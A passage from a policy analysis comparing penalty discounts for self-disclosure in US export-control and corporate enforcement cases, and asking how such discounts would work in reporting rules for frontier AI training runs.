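| Seagate, 2023 | Disk drives sold to Huawei | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | No |
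| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools sold to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% | Almost certainly not |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment sent to SMIC through South Korea | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% | Almost certainly not |
| Teledyne FLIR, 2026 | Cameras sent to a listed address, missing records and other breaches | Unknown | $1 million | Unknown | Unknown |

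The law firm Troutman confirms that GlobalFoundries, Integra and Exyte disclosed. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards 2026) credits Exyte with a disclosure but mentions none by Applied Materials or Teledyne FLIR. BIS described Applied Materials' penalty as the statutory maximum of twice the value of the transactions, which implies that the transactions totaled about $126 million. Cadence paid slightly more than twice the value of its sales. The base penalty for a disclosed violation can't exceed half the maximum, so it is very unlikely that Applied Materials or Cadence got credit for disclosing.

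In the table, the three companies that disclosed paid between 3 and 53 percent of the value of their goods, while Cadence and Applied Materials paid about 200 percent. But the violations also differed in seriousness. BIS charged Cadence with 61 violations and said it committed 57 of them with knowledge or reason to know that a violation would occur. The university it sold to was buying under an alias, and BIS linked the university to China's nuclear weapons program. GlobalFoundries sent wafers to a packaging company after a data-entry error kept the buyer out of its screening system. BIS would have fined Cadence far more than GlobalFoundries regardless of which company had disclosed.

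Penalties relative to sales vary almost as much among the companies that disclosed. GlobalFoundries and Integra both disclosed, and they settled within two months of each other, yet Integra's penalty was about 17 times as large relative to its sales. Integra had supplied Russia with parts, some of which were on a list of the items most useful to Russia's military. Seagate, which didn't disclose, paid a smaller share of its sales than Exyte, which did. Those two cases don't show that disclosing doubles a company's penalty, and the gap between Cadence and GlobalFoundries is no better as evidence that disclosing reduces it.

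Bosch and Applied Materials may be the closest to a fair comparison. Both were large suppliers to the chip industry or its customers, misread a rule, and sold goods worth tens of millions of dollars or more to a listed Chinese company. Applied Materials' trade group had concluded that equipment stopped counting as American once workers in South Korea had "substantially transformed" it, but that test comes from customs law and isn't in the export rules. Bosch disclosed and paid half the value of its sales, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales, or four times as much per dollar of goods.

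BIS's formula produces exactly a fourfold gap between a careless violation that the company disclosed and an egregious one that it didn't. Disclosure alone accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from BIS's view of how serious the case was, and chipmaking equipment is more sensitive than motion sensors for phones. Bosch's disclosure may have led BIS to view its case as less serious, but we can't tell by how much.

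The table also omits two large groups of companies that paid nothing: the roughly 97 percent of disclosers that historically faced no payment, and the companies that stayed silent and were not caught. A company deciding whether to disclose needs to know how large the second group is, but it can't learn that from settlements.

Exyte's case could make companies more hesitant to disclose. The goods were low-technology items such as flowmeters and voltage protectors, local suppliers handled some of the transfers, and Exyte investigated and disclosed as soon as it learned of them. Its penalty was still slightly more than half the value of the goods, and half is the maximum base penalty for a disclosed careless violation. BIS must therefore have either raised the base penalty or considered the case egregious. Troutman warns that companies may prefer to settle such problems internally if the government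 punishes disclosers more aggressively.

BIS also faces pressure for tougher penalties. Two weeks after the Applied Materials settlement, Peters (2026) told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum penalties were too low to punish and deter bad actors.

In two smaller cases, BIS imposed fines far larger than the value of the goods. It fined the machine-tool maker Haas Automation $1.5 million over parts worth about $29,000, and LuminUltra, which makes water-testing equipment, about $685,000 over goods worth about $34,000. Haas had 42 violations, and BIS accused LuminUltra of knowingly supplying Iran and making false statements in an export filing. These cases suggest that many violations or a deliberate lie in compute reporting could bring a serious fine, even though a late report has a low transaction value. That low value might still rule out a serious fine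 for one honest miscount.

### Programs built around a missing report

The two American programs most like compute reporting have produced very little data. In fiscal 2025, companies reported 2,166 boycott requests to BIS under the antiboycott rules. BIS fined one company that year, a General Dynamics subsidiary, which paid $44,750 for three violations, only one of which was a failure to report. These figures are equally consistent with companies rarely missing reports and with BIS rarely finding out when they do.

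The other program belongs to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. Investors must notify it before completing certain deals, such as some purchases of companies with sensitive technology. In fiscal 2024, CFIUS opened multiple investigations into possible filing violations after voluntary disclosures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025). So companies sometimes disclose that they missed a required filing, even though doing so can start an investigation.

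CFIUS also nearly doubled its site visits that year, from 43 to 79, and used them to interview senior executives about compliance. Short and Toffel's work on factories would predict more disclosures from companies that expect such a visit. The numbers are too small to test that, and a compute agency with 15 companies to watch would have the same problem. If three developers disclosed missed reports in its first year and one did in its second, the agency couldn't tell from the count whether developers were missing fewer reports or had stopped disclosing them.

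## Do predictable discounts help companies plan violations?

A published discount for self-disclosure can help a company plan a violation, because the company can work out the penalty in advance. Suppose an agency halves the penalty for companies that disclose their own violations, and a developer wants to keep a training run from the government until its new model is on sale. The developer could deliberately miss the July reporting deadline, launch the model in October and disclose the violation in November. But a developer whose engineer finds a missed report in December needs the same figure to decide whether to come forward, and the agency can't publish it for one developer without the other seeing it.

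American agencies disagree about what to do. BIS made its reductions less definite in 2024, and DOJ made its own more definite in 2025.

### The case for certainty

DOJ believes that companies don't come forward when they can't tell what disclosure will get them. In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the head of its Criminal Division, said that the cost and uncertainty of long investigations had deterred companies from working with prosecutors (*Head of the Criminal Division, Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). At the same time, his division replaced its presumption that it would decline to prosecute with a promise to decline. DOJ extended the policy to nearly all corporate crime in March 2026 and promised companies predictability (*Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*).

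A definite discount can also cost the agency less in forgiven fines. If an agency promises half off a $10 million fine, a company's board can budget $5 million. If the agency says only that it will take disclosure into account, a cautious board has to budget $10 million, even if the agency usually charges $4 million. The agency then forgives $6 million instead of $5 million, and fewer companies disclose.

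Defense lawyers report this kind of hesitation. In 2023, DOJ told companies with aggravating circumstances that they could still earn a declination if they disclosed "immediately" and gave "extraordinary" cooperation. DOJ defined neither word, which left those companies very unsure of their position, according to *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026).

The 2026 policy has a similar gap for export violations. Prosecutors can refuse a declination because of the "nature and seriousness" of an offense, and the National Security Division could decide that almost any export crime is serious. The division had reached only four public resolutions in ten years under its own policies, and two of those concerned organizations that were mostly victims of their employees' fraud. In April, Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) pointed out in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade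 Crime Disclosures* that companies may therefore wait to disclose until they see declinations in typical cases, which the division can't issue until companies disclose. The Bosch declination in June helped but left open how the division would treat a willful violation.

These lawyers represent companies that want lenient terms, so they would be expected to ask for more certainty. But they also advise the boards that decide whether to disclose, and if they find a policy unclear, their clients will too. The jump in cartel confessions after 1993, when DOJ made antitrust leniency automatic, is better evidence that certainty encourages disclosure. The early evidence from the 2025 policy is much weaker. Galeotti said in *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* that new disclosures had come in less than thirty days after the change, but he gave no number.

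OFAC instead defends certainty on the grounds that clear rules are easier to administer. It declined to judge companies' good faith and chose a bright-line test of whether it would have learned of the violation anyway. It expected about 125 disclosers a year, and investigating each one's motives would have taken far more work than checking whether a bank had filed a report. A compute agency with 15 companies to watch could investigate motives more often, so the argument is weaker there.

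Discretionary discounts also become harder to predict when the officials who decide them leave. BIS has lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff over the past year, according to Troutman. A company that relied on its lawyers' knowledge of how those officials decided cases can now predict its discount less reliably than one that can read the percentage in a regulation.

### The case for discretion

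BIS's old penalty guidelines allowed up to 25 percent off for a first violation and gave ranges for some other mitigating factors, but no ranges for aggravating factors. BIS removed all the percentages in September 2024, explaining that companies had drawn the wrong conclusion about what it owed them. For example, a company that concealed its first violation from investigators might still have expected the 25 percent. BIS also thought it impossible to write ranges that would fit every combination of facts.

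That experience is a better argument against publishing only the reductions, as BIS had done, than against publishing percentages in general. BIS could have corrected the impression by also publishing increases, such as 25 percent more for concealment. It also kept its most important reduction fairly predictable, since a disclosure still halves the ceiling on the base penalty.

DOJ has also made its discounts less predictable. In 2025, the Criminal Division promised 75 percent off the fine for a near miss. The 2026 policy changed this to a range of 50 to 75 percent, so the same company could pay twice as much.

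Critics in academia and advocacy groups object more to leniency than to its predictability. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett argued in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) that prosecutors let large companies settle on easy terms and seldom check whether they reform. The advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar argument about repeat offenders in *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019). In October 2021, Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of DOJ's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before.

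Such companies have learned what a settlement costs, and some may have decided that they can afford another. But the figure doesn't prove this, because a bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law twice than a company with 200. Many of these companies also never disclosed anything, so their cases are better evidence about second chances in general than about credit for coming forward. Boeing, for instance, got no self-disclosure credit when it settled a fraud charge over its 737 MAX aircraft in 2021. DOJ decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement, and in 2025 the two settled again without a conviction.

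Predictable penalties seem most useful for honest mistakes, and official discretion for deliberate violations. Companies don't plan honest mistakes, so knowing the penalty in advance does little harm, except perhaps by leading a company to spend less on its compute meter. A company that plans to conceal a run should have to worry about how officials will react. BIS already comes close to this approach, since it usually closes minor disclosures with a letter and keeps wide discretion over significant ones. A company planning a violation will therefore try to make it look minor.

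### Filing late on purpose

A developer that hides a training run until its model is on sale will probably describe the missed report as an oversight. Rules on promptness limit how long it can wait to disclose. DOJ's May 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* requires a company to disclose misconduct reasonably soon after learning of it, and to show that it did.

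"Reasonably soon" can mean several months. A DOJ official said in 2023 that prosecutors had accepted most disclosures made within about six months, according to Andrews and colleagues. The developer that misses a July deadline and discloses the violation in November would be well within that period. A strict agency would start counting in July because the developer knew about the violation from the first day, but the agency would need an email or a witness to prove that the developer knew.

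A company that misses the deadline may also still get a large discount. The chemical company Albemarle told DOJ in January 2018 about a bribery scheme that had earned it roughly $98.5 million. Albemarle had discovered the scheme 16 months earlier, according to JD Supra's *Better Late Than Never*. DOJ considered this too slow but still took 45 percent off the fine because Albemarle had cooperated and taken extensive corrective action, including dismissing 11 employees and withholding bonuses from 16 others.

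Agencies also reduce or refuse credit for deliberate and repeated violations. This is a better safeguard than promptness because it targets planned violations directly. It depends on proof of what managers knew when the violation is deliberate, and on which earlier violations count when it is repeated. DOJ has changed its rule on earlier violations several times. In 2022, it told prosecutors to consider criminal cases from the previous ten years and civil cases from the previous five, anywhere in the corporate family. In 2025, the Criminal Division counted only criminal cases from the previous five years that involved similar misconduct by the same entity. Under the 2026 policy, DOJ counts any criminal case from the previous five years and similar criminal misconduct from any time.

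A developer with three civil penalties for late compute reports would still have a clean record under the 2026 definition. BIS's rule would work better because BIS considers past warning letters as well as penalties, and in 2024 it removed a five-year limit on the earlier violations it considers. A compute agency would have so few developers to watch that it would easily notice a second late report from the same company.

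But rules on repeat offenders don't affect a first offense. When a reporting duty is new, every developer has a clean record, so each can save its one lightly penalized violation for the run it most wants to hide.

### Disclosing small violations

A company can also build goodwill by disclosing trivial errors. A developer might correct the rated speed of one cluster or the start date of a run every quarter, hoping officials will decide it is careful enough that they don't need to inspect it. Toffel and Short's work on factories suggests that this could work, since regulators inspected disclosing plants less.

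A company that uses BIS's fast track for disclosing minor violations doesn't have to send supporting documents or review the previous five years, and it decides for itself whether its violation is minor, as Vinson & Elkins' *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements* explains. A developer could describe a deliberate omission as a clerical error and probably receive only a warning letter.

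A developer that disclosed a planned violation as a minor mistake would take a real risk. If BIS suspects an aggravating factor, it can demand a full account, and a false statement in a disclosure is a separate violation. A pattern of similar errors is also an aggravating factor, so a developer that keeps reporting the same mistake should eventually lose access to the fast track for minor violations. OFAC refuses credit for a disclosure that is materially incomplete.

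These rules work fairly well against a company that lies about the violation it discloses, but they do little about one that truthfully discloses a small violation and says nothing about an unrelated large one. BIS gives no credit for the hidden violation, but the company disclosed the small one to get less scrutiny. BIS can prevent it from getting that only by inspecting frequent disclosers as often as everyone else.

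### Avoiding an inquiry, or keeping its results private

Silence is an aggravating factor only if a company has found its violation, so a company might decide not to look. BIS warned against this "self-blinding" in a July 2023 note with DOJ and OFAC. BIS said it also judges a company on whether its compliance program finds problems, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ, BIS, and OFAC Issue Inter-Agency Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*.

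The warning is weaker than it sounds, because BIS has not specified how much a poor compliance program affects a penalty, and a company that never investigated leaves little evidence that it stayed ignorant on purpose.

Some companies investigate misconduct, fix the problem and tell nobody. According to Andrews and colleagues, these companies reason that DOJ may never find the misconduct, and that they can still earn a large reduction by cooperating if it does. The lawyers advise companies that stay silent to investigate thoroughly and be ready to cooperate. Technical violations outside the government's current priorities are the most likely to stay private, partly because companies expect the next administration to have different priorities.

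DOJ has made this strategy cheaper over the years. Under its 2016 pilot program for bribery cases, a company could get at most 25 percent off the bottom of the fine range if it didn't disclose, and 50 percent if it did. In 2023, DOJ raised those limits to 50 and 75 percent. If the fine range starts at $10 million, the lowest fine for a company that stays silent but cooperates after getting caught fell from $7.5 million to $5 million. Disclosing could still save it another $2.5 million. In practice, no company that failed to make a timely and voluntary disclosure received the full 50 percent in a bribery settlement under the 2023 policy, though Albemarle and the aviation company AAR each received 45 percent.

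BIS's aggravating factor is the direct answer to companies that investigate and stay silent, and it should work where the investigation leaves records.

Exporters also have a reason to disclose that is unrelated to discounts. Once a company knows that it exported goods illegally, the export rules generally forbid it from servicing, financing or otherwise dealing with those goods. Vinson & Elkins warns that companies that keep quiet about a small violation often run into this ban later, when a customer needs a repair. Under the November 2026 chip rule, an exporter whose missing report made a shipment unlicensed could be barred from maintaining $40 million of its customer's chips until it had told BIS. A developer that failed to report a training run would not face this problem, because no current American compute rule stops it from using the model.

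### Waiting until exposure is near

With a fixed discount, a company can also wait to disclose until a journalist calls. DOJ tries to prevent this by refusing a declination when exposure is imminent. The Extreme Networks case in October 2026 was the first public test of what happens to a company that discloses that late.

Extreme Networks first heard about some of the misconduct from a whistleblower in April 2022. It investigated, then reopened its inquiry after receiving more allegations several months later. In October, a journalist contacted the company with evidence that employees in Russia might have broken the law on purpose. The company went to DOJ days before the article appeared, according to Morrison Foerster. The sales had brought in less than $500,000. The company paid DOJ and OFAC more than $2.5 million, as Appel (2026) reported in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution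 agreement for alleged sanctions violations*.

Paying a total of five times the revenue should discourage other companies from waiting to disclose, but most of that total was OFAC's penalty. Because it lost the declination, the company paid a criminal fine of only about $488,000 and took on three years of obligations under its agreement. DOJ was lenient because the company had investigated in good faith from the start. A company that knew everything in April and deliberately waited would deserve much less credit, but it too would tell prosecutors that it had still been investigating.

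Still, this safeguard is easier to apply than one that depends on motive, because prosecutors can compare the date of a journalist's email with the date of the disclosure. DOJ's rule on internal whistleblowers would now help too, since it would give a company in Extreme Networks' position at most 120 days from the April report. The exception would have expired in August, well before the journalist contacted the company.

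### When executives make the plan

Hiding a frontier training run would probably take a decision by senior managers, since a junior engineer has little reason to do it and limited means. DOJ's older policies treated senior managers' involvement in misconduct as an aggravating circumstance. The cable manufacturer General Cable disclosed foreign bribery, cooperated and took extensive corrective steps. In its December 2016 settlement, it still had to pay a $20 million criminal penalty and sign a non-prosecution agreement, partly because certain high-level executives had knowingly failed to control the payments.

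The Criminal Division dropped executive involvement from its list of aggravating factors in May 2025, and the department-wide policy of 2026 leaves it out too. This helps a company that starts to investigate without knowing whether its executives were involved. As Davis Polk notes, the company will still receive a declination if they were, so it has less reason to stop looking. But the change also removes a penalty for violations that executives plan. Prosecutors can still refuse a declination if the offense was serious, egregious or widespread. A hidden training run that only five people knew about might be serious or egregious, but it would not be widespread.

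DOJ instead relies on the threat of prosecuting individuals. To earn the credit, a company has to identify everyone involved, whatever their rank, and hand over the evidence about them. An executive who planned to hide a run and disclose it later would have to turn himself in. That should discourage most executives if hiding the run is a crime. But California's and New York's laws on frontier AI impose civil fines on the developer, not its managers. Under such laws, an executive could plan the violation, approve the disclosure and let the company pay the fine.

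### Taking back a gain in time

Disgorgement is supposed to ensure that a company can't profit from a violation even if it gets every other form of credit. It works when the violation produces sales. Bosch, for example, could subtract its costs from its sales to Huawei to calculate a pre-tax profit of $11.4 million. A developer that hides a training run gains secrecy or time rather than sales to a forbidden customer, and neither gain appears in its accounts.

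Suppose the developer launches its model three months earlier than it would have if it had reported the run and answered the government's questions. If the model earns a profit of $40 million a month, one could argue that the developer should give up $120 million. The developer would reply that its customers would have bought the model three months later anyway, so it gained only three months' use of the money, which is worth $2.4 million at 8 percent annual interest. But if the early launch won customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a rival, the true gain could be well over $120 million. To estimate the gain, an agency would need to know what customers and rivals would have done without the early launch, which economists could dispute for years.

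The developer might also owe little or nothing. BIS's 2024 proposal required companies to report their runs and answer questions, but not to wait for permission before launching. The developer could therefore argue that it would have launched on the same day if it had reported, so the missing report earned it no money. The agency might recover only the wages the developer saved by not preparing the report.

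The benefit of secrecy is even harder to value in money. A developer may hide a run because it fears that officials will ask for tighter security, or that the figures will leak to a competitor. It benefits by avoiding those risks. An agency can't take that benefit away, so it has to rely on the fine.

### What half off a $1 million fine is worth

The fines in American AI laws are very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent about $490 million to train its Grok 4 model.

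California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the state halved the maximum fine for self-disclosure, the developer would save $500,000. A $490 million training run that lasts 100 days costs about $4.9 million a day, so the saving would pay for less than two and a half hours of it.

The table compares the value of a 50 percent penalty discount under several laws with the cost of a training run, assumed to be 500 million dollars or euros. Only BIS has a formula that halves the penalty, so the discounts in the other rows are hypothetical. The BIS row assumes an egregious violation with no transaction value, and the EU row assumes a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion.

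| Law | Maximum fine | Saving at 50% off | Saving as a share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS export rules | $374,474 | $187,237 | 0.04% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | 0.3% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €300 million | €150 million | 30% |

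These percentages show the scale on which developers make decisions. A company that commits $500 million to a model won't change its launch date to save $500,000. But the percentages don't show whether a violation would be profitable, because they are based on the cost of a run, not on what a developer gains by hiding it.

The cap on fines matters more than the discount, partly because a low cap can prevent any discount from bringing disclosures. Suppose that disclosing costs a developer an extra $300,000 in legal fees, and that the agency finds 20 percent of hidden runs. If the maximum fine is $1 million, staying silent costs the developer $200,000 on average, while disclosing would cost $300,000 even if the agency waived the whole fine. If the maximum were $100 million, staying silent would cost $20 million on average, and disclosing with an 85 percent discount would cost $15.3 million.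 A discount can encourage disclosure only when the fine is large compared with the other costs of coming forward.

Second, under a $1 million cap, a company knows the most it can be fined, whether or not it knows its discount in advance. If hiding a run is worth $12 million to a developer, it can plan to pay the full fine and still keep $11 million. Making the discount vague or abolishing it wouldn't deter that developer.

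A developer may have more to lose than the fine. If it is publicly found to have hidden a training run, it could lose government contracts or the trust of regulators who decide other matters, and BIS can ban a company from exporting. Prosecutors or an attorney general might also count one hidden run as many violations. If the run meant four missed quarterly reports and the law treated each day of delay separately, a maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add up to hundreds of millions. SB 53 doesn't spell out how to count a violation that lasts for months, so a developer in California can't be sure of its worst case until a court decides.
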